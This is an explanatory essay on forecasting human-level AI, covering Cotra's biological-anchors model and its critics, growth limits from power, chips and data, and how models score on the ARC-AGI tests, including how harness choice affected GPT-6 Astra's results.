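Moravec and Kurzweil asked when computers would be fast enough to run a mind. With deep learning, however, training a model takes more computing than running it. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, could run on a machine perhaps ten times as powerful as a desktop computer. According to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, training it on the same machine would have taken tens to hundreds of years, so OpenAI used a supercomputer for a few months. A forecaster therefore needs to know how many operations it takes to train a human-level model, and when a developer will be able to pay for them.

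The most influential attempt at this came from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which also published Carlsmith's report on the brain. She announced it in September 2020, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, and warned that her estimates were still changing. Cotra asked in what year a developer could first afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose many running copies would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Although she defined the model by its effects, it would probably have to be about as capable as a person to have them. Her date is for when the training becomes affordable, and building the model would take somewhat longer.

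She concentrated on computation because it seemed to be the scarcest input. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, summarised the evidence in 2022. The computation used in training had grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010, while better algorithms had cut the amount needed for a fixed image-recognition task by a factor of only 44 between 2012 and 2019.

### Cotra's biological anchors

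Cotra started with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Engineers' products are often less efficient than nature's, so she allowed an artificial network ten times as much, or 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. At about ten operations a second for each parameter, such a network would have 10¹⁵ parameters, ten thousand times as many as GPT-3. Larger networks need more training data. Using researchers' measurements of how much more, Cotra estimated that training would take about 10³⁰ FLOP, provided that the model gets useful feedback from every second of experience. At 10¹⁶ operations for each second, that is 10¹⁴ seconds of experience, or about three million years.

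Feedback often takes longer than a second. A program that predicts the next word of a text finds out at once whether it was right, but someone who starts a company may wait ten years. Cotra's term for this delay is the effective horizon length: roughly, how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. The cost of training rises in proportion:

training compute ≈ 10³⁰ FLOP × effective horizon in seconds

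The seconds measure experience, not clock time. For a language model, one second is the three or four words a person reads in that time. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty, and she divided the possible values, from one second to a billion seconds (about 32 years), into three bands.

She also made three estimates based more directly on biology. The lifetime anchor is the number of operations a brain performs between birth and age 32. The evolution anchor is the number performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons. The genome anchor is based on the assumption that researchers could imitate evolution's search through short genomes that code for large brains. The model would then have only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, but each trial would take years of experience, because a brain has to develop before anyone can judge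 it.

The table takes Cotra's medians from Epoch AI and her weights from *Biological Anchors*. Epoch AI swaps the weights for the short and long horizons.

| Anchor | Feedback or period counted | Median FLOP, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain, birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | Several years per trial | 10³³ | 10% |
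| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animals with neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

The other half of the model estimates what developers can afford. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost $10 quadrillion, more than a hundred times the world's annual output. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a million-fold. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the amount of computation needed every two to three and a half years, down to a floor that differed between anchors. In her forecast, the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending would then double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of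 the largest national economy. She cited megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project as precedents for that ceiling.

The medium-horizon anchor shows how these assumptions produce a date. Its training requirement starts at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, and Cotra expected better algorithms to halve this every two years, up to a thousandfold reduction. The requirement therefore reaches its minimum of 3 × 10³¹ FLOP after 20 years, in 2040. By 2044 a dollar buys about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, nearly 800 times as much as in 2020. If the American economy grows by 3 per cent a year, 1 per cent of it in 2044 is about $430 billion, enough to buy 3.3 × 10³¹ FLOP. On these central values, a developer could afford to train the model in about 2044.

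The long-horizon and evolution anchors make the combined date later. Cotra's model gave an 8 per cent chance before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. Its median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

*Biological Anchors* tests how far other assumptions would move this result. The test changed the weights, cut the ceiling on spending to 0.1 per cent of GDP, slowed the fall in prices to a halving every 3.5 years, and sped up algorithmic progress to a halving every 1.5 years. The median moved only to about 2065. This is limited evidence that the model is stable, because the faster algorithms offset much of the effect of the other changes.

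In 2022 Cotra brought her personal median forward by ten years, to 2040. Epoch AI's comparison of forecasts puts her revised chances at 15 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2050. Her main reason was that she now thought a model able to automate most of AI research would be enough, because it would speed up the work on everything else. Such a model could be smaller and learn from shorter tasks. She had also underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, and deep learning had kept improving with scale for two more years. Because the shift came mostly from requiring less of the model, it shows how much the forecast depends on the definition used.

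### The lifetime and evolution anchors

Before Cotra's adjustments, the lifetime anchor is a single multiplication:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

In September 2025 Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 500 times this figure. Grok 4 could not do a capable person's intellectual work across nearly all fields, so a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the methods of 2025. One likely reason is that evolution has already shaped a baby's brain to look for certain patterns and learn from them quickly.

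Cotra expected the raw figure to be too low, and her median of 10²⁸ FLOP is ten thousand times higher. She argued that if the threshold were near the raw figure, a project on the scale of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, would quite likely have transformed the world. Grok 4's training used only a twentieth of 10²⁸ FLOP. But Cotra's figure is for the algorithms of 2020. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year after that, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms, and even her higher figure was too low.

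For the evolution anchor, the period since the first neurons is about 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra multiplied it by the number of animals alive at any moment and by the computing that an average one does. Nearly all of them are tiny, so she gave the average animal the nervous system of a nematode worm:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁰ animals × 10⁵ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

This is 2 × 10¹⁴ times Grok 4's training compute. The time it takes to close such a gap is

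years = log(2 × 10¹⁴) / log(yearly growth factor)

which gives about 20 years if training compute grows fivefold each year and 98 years if it grows by a factor of 1.4. Fivefold is close to the recent rate at the frontier. A factor of 1.4 is what remains if budgets stop growing and price-performance doubles every two years. The same anchor therefore falls either inside the window that closes in 2051 or in the 2120s.

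The earlier date is not physically credible. Current data-centre chips perform very roughly 10¹² operations per joule, so 10⁴¹ FLOP would take 10²⁹ joules, or about a billion years of the world's present electricity output. Even an ideal computer at Landauer's limit, erasing one bit per operation, would need nearly three years of that output.

Few people think that engineers would have to repeat evolution animal by animal, so the number serves mainly as an upper bound. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues that this bound may be far too low. Cotra counted only the computation inside nervous systems, but a program that repeated evolution would also have to simulate the animals' environment.

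### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in 2021. He observed that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that a human-level machine will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy too differently for the comparison to mean anything. Yudkowsky argued that they use computation just as differently, and that matching the two seems reasonable only because people know so little about how either turns computation into thought. *Biological Anchors* compares this reasoning to that of a Victorian scientist who notices that the moon travels through space and concludes that ships will too once they are as large as the moon.

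Yudkowsky argued that the date when machines reach human-level thought depends on how much hardware exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware is needed at each level of knowledge. Forecasters have a graph only for the first. He also thought that an estimate based on biology is more likely to be too high than too low, because researchers rarely forget more efficient methods, so the computing needed by the best known method tends to fall. Someone who in 2006 took the total computation done by evolution as the requirement would have overshot, because researchers went on to use gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's parameters during training, which needs far less computing than evolution's trial and error. Yudkowsky thought that by 2050 researchers would have moved on to something that Cotra's model didn't include.

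Cotra's model assumes that better algorithms halve the computing needed for training every two or three years. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought this misrepresents how algorithms improve. It implies that researchers in 2021 could have matched anything deep learning achieved that year by using the techniques of 2006 and about 50 times as much computing, which he did not believe. He also pointed out that her median forecast fell 30 years after her report. The writer Charles Platt had observed long before that forecasts of AI always put it about 30 years away.

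Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targeted assumptions Cotra had not made about how developers would build such a system, or about how directly her estimates of computation translate into a date. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he conceded most of the weaknesses that critics had listed but still found the method useful for setting limits on a plausible date. This is a fair defence of the method, but it is a much weaker claim than the one suggested by the median of 2050, which most readers remember.

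Other defenders replied that computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so a forecaster who can follow just one input should choose computing. They also thought Yudkowsky had been unfair to Moravec. In Yudkowsky's essay, written as a dialogue, an imaginary Moravec predicts human-level AI for about 2010. The real Moravec expected a supercomputer as fast as the brain by then, and human-level machines decades later.

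### Why Cotra's date looks late

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, compares the model's assumptions with events. Its numbers come from John Crox's 2025 review of Tom Davidson's later version of the model, which added the effect of AI systems speeding up AI research. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, to grow 3.6-fold a year. According to Epoch AI's data and projections, it grows 10.7-fold a year, with computation growing 3.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3.0-fold.

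The retrospective puts the gap in Cotra's model at about twelve orders of magnitude. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would close it in nearly 22 years, and growth of 10.7-fold a year in less than 12. When Crox put the new rates into Davidson's model, its median date moved to 2030.

Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close. Most of the error came from algorithms, which she had expected to improve by about 30 per cent a year. She wrote that she had spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was the 44-fold gain in image recognition, which meant that the computation needed had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she thought progress would be harder to make on a transformative model than on a narrow task with a clear score. But the image task was old, researchers had already found most of the easy gains on it, and progress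 at the frontier was faster.

The rate of algorithmic progress is still very uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Efficiency therefore grows between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year. Over ten years, the low rate would multiply efficiency by about 400 and the high rate by about 17 million.

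The relative importance of hardware and software depends on which level of performance one holds fixed, and a single yearly multiplier does not show this. In the debate over Yudkowsky's essay, a defender of Cotra's approach compared Fritz, which won the computer chess championship in 1995, with a modern program. Modern software could have won that title with about 50 times less computing, while modern hardware gave an advantage of well over a thousandfold, so hardware looks much more important. But the old software could hardly have reached the modern level on any computer, so by that measure software looks more important.

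Yudkowsky's objection has held up better than his specific expectation. The retrospective finds that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning and that progress since 2020 has been smooth and measurable, as Cotra had bet it would be. The one large change came around 2024 with reasoning models, which use more computation to work out each answer. But Yudkowsky also said that nobody could graph the growth of knowledge and that biological estimates would tend to be too high, and Cotra's largest error was in her graph of that growth, which made her date too late.

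### How fast the inputs are growing

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. This is faster than the 3.6-fold in Crox's comparison, which includes projections of what companies plan to do. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025), Pilz and colleagues explained much of the growth using data on 500 machines built since 2019. The speed of the leading machines rose 2.5-fold a year, with more chips and faster chips contributing about equally. Their power consumption and hardware cost doubled every year.

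Developers achieved the rest of the fivefold growth partly by training for longer. They can't keep extending their runs, because eventually a rival who starts later on better chips will finish first.

When Pilz and colleagues wrote, the largest machine was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and needed 300 megawatts of power. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity*, the largest in operation was Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. Power had roughly tripled in a year and a half, slightly faster than doubling every year. Pilz and colleagues calculated that if the trend continued, the leading machine of June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, as much as nine large nuclear reactors produce.

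Capital spending has kept pace. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware (2026). The figure covers everything they build, including data centres that serve customers, so it is an upper limit on what they spend on developing AI.

Epoch AI measures the resulting progress with its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. It estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, so a model that passes hard tests scores higher than one that passes the same number of easy ones. GPT-4 scored 125.8 when it came out in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The best score has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. These scores are good evidence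 that models are improving steadily, but poor evidence of how far they have to go, because the scale doesn't mark a human level and covers only abilities that people have written tests for.

Greater ability has not always required more training compute. Epoch AI concluded in 2025, in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, that GPT-5 had probably taken less computation to train than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, although GPT-5 was clearly more capable. This is an estimate because OpenAI published no figures. OpenAI's researchers had found that they could gain more by training a smaller model to reason through problems, using trial and error with rewards for correct answers, than by training a larger model on more text. Reasoning models also use more computation when they answer.

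GPT-5 is evidence against forecasts that infer ability directly from the size of a training run, since they would have predicted a less capable model than its predecessor. It is much weaker evidence that hardware no longer matters. Reasoning training was at first a small part of the total, so OpenAI could expand it many times at little cost. Once it makes up most of a run, expanding it further costs as much as expanding any other part of training, and for this reason Epoch AI expected the next generation to use larger training runs again.

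### How long the growth can last

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model mostly repackages the assumption that Moore's law will continue, since with enough growth a developer can eventually afford to meet any anchor, however absurd. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* replies that every forecast has to assume many things, including that no meteor strikes first, and can still be informative about the date. But 25 years of exponential growth is much less certain than 25 years without a meteor strike.

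Limits on electricity supply will end this trend well before 2051. The world generates about 31,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 3,500 gigawatts. A data centre that uses 1 gigawatt now and doubles its use every year would need about a tenth of American electricity by the early 2030s and all of the world's in about 12 years. After 25 years it would need 34 million gigawatts, about a fifth of the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growth will probably slow much sooner than 12 years from now, because other users want electricity too and because power stations and transmission lines take years to build.

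When power stops growing, computation can still grow if chips do more per joule. Pilz and colleagues found that the energy efficiency of leading machines had improved by about 34 per cent a year, doubling roughly every two and a half years. That is close to the rate Cotra assumed for prices, but far below fivefold a year.

Electricity is probably the tightest limit in the near term. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated how large a training run each constraint would permit by the end of the decade. Power would allow about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4, and the supply of chips would allow about 9 × 10²⁹. Chip supply is limited less by etching the processors than by packaging them and making high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside each processor and supplies it with data. Faster processors are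 of little use without more of this memory, because they would have to wait for data.

The same study found a more distant limit, set by the time signals take to travel. Training proceeds in steps, and each must finish before the next begins. Beyond a certain number of chips, adding more no longer shortens a step, because the chips spend the time exchanging results. Sevilla and colleagues put this limit at about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP for existing methods.

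Whether data will limit growth is harder to judge. In *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Pictures, video and model-written text could extend the supply. Models can also learn by trial and error, without new human text, where a computer can check their answers, as it can in much of mathematics and programming. Nobody has shown that this works as well where checking takes months or depends on taste, which is another form of Cotra's horizon problem.

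The money available also limits how long this growth can last. At 77 per cent growth a year, the four companies' investment would exceed the present output of the whole world economy in about nine years. Investors will stop long before that unless AI itself makes the economy grow much faster, and a forecast that relies on such growth assumes much of what it is meant to prove.

Training compute could keep growing despite these limits. If it grows fivefold a year for five more years from Grok 4's level, then 1.4-fold a year for another 20, the largest run around 2051 would use about 10³³ FLOP, or about 2.6 million times as much as Grok 4. If algorithms also improve only as far as Cotra's cautious floors, that run would pass her lifetime, short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon anchors. It would only just reach the long-horizon anchor, which falls to about 10³³ FLOP after the ten-thousand-fold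 gain she allowed there, and it would fall far short of the evolution anchor. Whether hardware is sufficient within the quarter century therefore depends mostly on whether a model must learn from tasks that take months or years to judge.

Those who expect faster progress reply that better algorithms can take over when hardware slows, especially if AI systems do the research. Davidson's version of the model includes this effect, and it brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043 even with the old growth rates. The idea is reasonable, but gains in efficiency must also have a limit, although nobody knows what it is. Tripling every year for 25 years would multiply efficiency by about 850 billion. A training run that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would then take about 10¹⁴, which a $999 graphics card can do in one second. Cotra allowed for gains of between a hundred-fold and a hundred-thousand-fold above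 the 2020 level.

Automated researchers would also need computers to run experiments, not just to think. AI researchers test an idea by training models with it, and many ideas that succeed in small models fail in large ones. If experiments are the bottleneck, a million automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would soon have to wait to use them. Choosing experiments better might help a lot, but no one has measured how much. Davidson's model requires an estimate of how far research effort can replace computation, and the ten years he took off Cotra's date depend on that estimate.

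## The case that computing power is not what is missing

Some researchers grant that computers already match the brain's speed, or soon will, but still don't expect larger training runs to produce human-level thought. They think current methods lack something that people have and that larger runs won't add. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made an early version of this case in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Programs of that period applied explicit rules to symbols. Dreyfus argued that people instead rely on bodily skill and long familiarity, as when a driver or a nurse notices what matters in a situation. A programmer who tries to write this skill down as rules needs further rules for when each one applies, then rules for applying those, without end, and a faster computer would only get through them sooner.

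Dreyfus underrated how well programs could do particular tasks. He wrote dismissively about computer chess in 1965, and a chess program beat him in 1967. But programs based on hand-written rules did stall on vision, speech and common sense, much as he expected, and researchers made progress on these problems by having networks learn from examples. His argument doesn't apply directly to today's systems, because nobody wrote their skills down as rules. Critics now have to show that learning from examples also leaves something out, and they disagree about what.

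### LeCun and models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the convolutional networks behind much of image recognition, was Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, when he left to co-found AMI Labs. Large language models (LLMs) learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. LeCun told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that LLMs have a market but will not lead to human-level intelligence, because predicting tokens doesn't give a system an understanding of the world.

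LeCun calls the missing part a world model, which he described as something that predicts what the world will be like after an action (Brown University, 2026). A machine could use such a model to plan, by trying out actions in it and choosing those that lead to its goal. LeCun thinks world models have to learn from video, sound and other noisy data. He said an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars behind it was counting on LLMs to reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS". He has a commercial interest in saying so, since AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to build the alternative, though his opponents' commercial interests are larger.

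His main argument against text is about quantity. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* quotes him as saying that a four-year-old has seen as much data as the biggest LLM. A rough calculation supports this. On Moravec's figures for the retina, each of the million nerve fibres from an eye sends about one byte a second, if every report is a simple yes or no. A child who is awake for 11 hours a day has about 58 million waking seconds in four years:

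2,000,000 fibres × 1 byte a second × 58,000,000 seconds ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

A collection of 25 trillion tokens, at four bytes each, is the same size, and developers have reported training sets on that scale.

Bytes are a crude measure, though. One moment of vision is almost identical to the next, so most of the child's data is redundant, while text is a dense summary of what people found worth recording. LeCun answers that blind children learn through touch, but they probably receive far less data that way than sighted children do and still grow up just as intelligent, so the amount of sensory data can't be what matters. His argument is stronger if it is about the kind of data, because acting on the physical world might teach things that text doesn't contain.

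### Moravec's paradox and the missing household robot

Moravec himself supplied the best-known evidence that dealing with the physical world is the hard part for machines. In *Mind Children* (1988), he observed that computers can match adults at intelligence tests or draughts far more easily than they can match a one-year-old at perception and movement, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that this is because seeing and moving have evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning over a very short time. People find the older skills effortless because so much of the brain is devoted to them.

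LeCun made a similar argument in a Fortune article (2026), saying that LLMs succeed "because language is easy" and that systems which can pass the bar exam and write code still don't deal with the real world. He said this is why there are no domestic robots and no "level-five" cars, which could drive themselves anywhere a person could. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he repeated both examples at a conference in the summer of 2026 and said that LLMs were "completely useless, essentially" on signals such as video from industrial sensors. He is right about the cars, but level five is a very demanding standard. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, although only within areas their operators have chosen.

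The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a large society of AI researchers, was more hopeful. Its panel report on the future of the field, AAAI (2025), agreed that nobody could yet build a robot with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks. But it found no intrinsic obstacle and suggested that researchers might already have some or most of the building blocks. It considered a body not strictly necessary but helpful for learning about causes, because text leaves out the mundane facts that writers assume their readers know, and a system that only watches video doesn't learn how to act. A robot can push something, see what happens and correct its idea of what causes what.

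Moravec took the paradox as support for the hardware argument, since he thought perception was hard mainly because it needs so much computing. The evidence now counts against that explanation, because processors that cost about $1,000 have reached his figure for the brain's speed, but the general-purpose household robot he predicted for 2010 still doesn't exist. One likely reason is a shortage of training data, since the internet holds trillions of words but no comparable record of forces and movements. That would be a version of Hanson's old objection that the field lacked knowledge more than speed. Other obstacles, such as motors, hands, batteries and safety, have little to do with intelligence. The lack of such robots therefore counts much more against Kurzweil's forecast, which includes physical skills, than against human-level machine intelligence in the narrower sense.

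### Marcus and the unfamiliar case

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, thinks neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data and fail unpredictably on others. More data, in his view, widens the range of cases they handle well but doesn't make them more dependable outside it. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, wrote that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into the idea that scaling would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser name for human-level machine intelligence, and that pure scaling had failed to do so. He told Hoffmann in *‘Not on the Best Path’* that LLMs had reached "a point of diminishing returns". He doesn't think AGI is impossible. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports his view that AGI could bring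 the revolution that LLMs probably never will.

One of Marcus's favourite pieces of evidence is a 2025 experiment in which researchers at Apple gave reasoning models classic puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs one at a time between three pegs, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved small versions of the puzzles and failed on large ones. Marcus argued in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, that this showed even the newest reasoning models could not reason reliably beyond their training data.

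The arithmetic of the puzzle allows another reading. A stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 moves for 7 discs, 1,023 for 10 and 4,095 for 12. Suppose a model knows the method perfectly but makes a slip in one move out of every thousand. Its chance of finishing without an error is

0.999¹²⁷ ≈ 88%, 0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 36%, 0.999⁴⁰⁹⁵ ≈ 2%

Accuracy collapses even though the model's understanding does not change. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the models lacked the method, but good evidence for Marcus's complaint about reliability. To have a 99 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake, a worker can make only about one error per 100,000 steps. A conventional program of a few lines makes none.

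Models can also write such a program and run it. It's hard to say whose side this supports, because Marcus has long argued for hybrids that combine neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI, and a language model that writes and runs code is a kind of hybrid. Many researchers share his view that symbolic methods are needed. Of those who answered AAAI's questions on reasoning, 62 per cent thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning.

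### Learning on the job, and from less

A new employee gets better at a job by doing it, but an LLM's parameters normally stay fixed after training. Whatever it learns during a task is lost unless another program saves notes and feeds them back. Developers can train the model further on new material, but this tends to damage older skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that scaling will leave six problems unsolved: continual learning, hierarchical planning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who also ran AI at Tesla, takes the lack of continual learning seriously too. In *The last few months have been devastating*, Marcus cites Karpathy's October 2025 estimate that AGI was a decade away.

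Data efficiency is the easiest of the six to quantify. A child hears perhaps five or ten million words a year, so a 20-year-old has heard 100 to 200 million. A model trained on 25 trillion tokens has received more than 100,000 times as much text. But LeCun's comparison makes the two totals equal by counting what the child sees. If he is right, children learn from as much data as models do, but of a different kind, so critics can't fully rely on both his argument and the one from data efficiency.

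The comparison also overstates the models' inefficiency. Evolution has given the child a head start, which was also a problem with Cotra's lifetime anchor. A leading model also learns more law, medicine and programming languages from its text than any 20-year-old knows. The inefficiency matters most where little data exists, such as a new scientific field or a single company's practices. Hardware may help a little even there, since larger networks generally learn more from the same examples.

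### What the AAAI survey asked

AAAI also surveyed researchers for its panel report, and the result is usually cited as evidence that such doubts are common. In the survey, 76 per cent of respondents considered "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* narrowed this finding to large language models, although the respondents were doubting every current approach.

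The article also attributed the answer to all 475 researchers who took the survey, but respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 per cent answered those on robots and other embodied systems. If the AGI questions drew similar shares, the 76 per cent is a share of about 150 to 260 people. Two-thirds of all respondents worked mainly at universities, about a fifth were students, and 19 per cent worked in corporate research.

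The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were only months old, so some respondents may have counted them as a current approach and others as a new one. The question also didn't cover when AGI would arrive. Someone who expects a decisive new idea in 2030 could truthfully have answered "very unlikely". The survey is therefore evidence against the hardware argument, but it provides little evidence about whether AGI will arrive within a quarter century.

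### Chollet's definition and the tests built on it

François Chollet, a French software engineer and AI researcher, made the objection measurable in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. By this definition, a program that plays chess well after millions of games has skill, but its intelligence depends on how little experience it needed. A developer with enough data and computing power can achieve almost any level of skill at a fixed task, so more hardware could raise scores on most tests without increasing intelligence.

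Chollet published a test, ARC-AGI-1, along with the definition. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a paper from the organisation he co-founded to run these tests, describes the whole series. Each task in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per task. Every task is different, so memorising answers doesn't help.

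The best score in a 2020 contest with 913 teams was about 20 per cent, from a program that searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written operations. Scores barely changed until 2024, although language models grew enormously in those years. According to the paper, even the base models of March 2026, which answer without first working through the problem, did poorly. This is the best evidence for the critics' case, because it shows that years of growth in training did not produce a simple human ability.

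Two new methods then raised the scores quickly. With test-time training, a model adjusts its parameters on the few examples it is given before it answers. The best such system in the 2024 contest scored 55.5 per cent, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The other method was reasoning, which OpenAI introduced with its models o1 and o3. ARC Prize has since verified a score of 98 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chollet was right that larger models alone would not pass his test, but developers found the missing ideas in only about five years and did not have to replace language models to use them.

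ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but combines several rules in each task, so people need about five minutes to solve one. The winner of that year's contest, which limited entrants' computing power, scored 24 per cent. Larger commercial models improved rapidly on the test, but the foundation suspects that training on similar tasks inflated their scores. A developer can have a model invent new tasks of the same type, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful attempts, millions of times over. Google's Gemini 3 used the test's own number code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta) in its reasoning although nobody had given it the code, which suggests that its training included a lot of ARC material.

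The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of 135 small video games on a 64-by-64 grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous contest, explains that the new version was meant to also test exploration, planning, memory and the ability to find a goal. Nobody tells the player the rules or what counts as winning, so the player has to work out both by making moves and seeing what changes. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and they gave the private games different mechanics from the public ones to make training for the test harder.

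The score measures efficiency in moves:

level score = (human moves / model's moves)²

The human figure comes from people who completed the level on their first attempt. A model that takes twice as many moves gets 25 per cent for that level, later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero. At launch the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. Squaring the ratio of human moves to model moves exaggerates the gap, but only to a degree, because the test stops a model after about five times the human number of moves, so any finished level earns at least about 4 per cent. Opus 4.6 scored less than the 0.8 per cent a model would have earned by slowly finishing the first two levels of every five-level game.

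Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two of them completed every level. This is the basis for the foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, but an ordinary person who tried them all would probably fail some.

### From 0.5 per cent to 62.7, and to 99.9

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the same set of games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On the same day ARC Prize reported a score of 99.9 per cent for the same model. The two runs used different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and carries information from one turn to the next. The lower score came with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and let Astra keep only the notes it chose to write down. The higher score came with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory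 features that OpenAI designed. It kept Astra's hidden reasoning from turn to turn and condensed long histories so that the model could build on earlier work.

Memory made more difference than the amount of reasoning. At the lowest reasoning setting, Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter, well above its best result without the adapter. The 99.9 per cent result with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000 for the 62.7 per cent result without it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warned against a widely circulated comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had used the Standard harness, so the like-for-like improvement is from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

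A harness can also raise a model's score by supplying human insight into the task. Before the launch, a harness that researchers had built around a few public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game and left it at 0 on another. The Provider Adapter is less open to this objection because it is a general memory manager and contains no advice about the games. But outsiders can't inspect Astra's training data, so they can't rule out that OpenAI trained it on many similar games.

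By Chollet's definition, which is based on efficiency, the most important result is how little experience Astra needed. With the adapter, it used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels, and on average about half as many. But whether Astra is more efficient than a person depends on which resource is counted. The 99.9 per cent run cost about $340 for each of the set's 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Astra also remains far less efficient than a person if everything it read during training counts as experience.

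### How the sceptical predictions have fared

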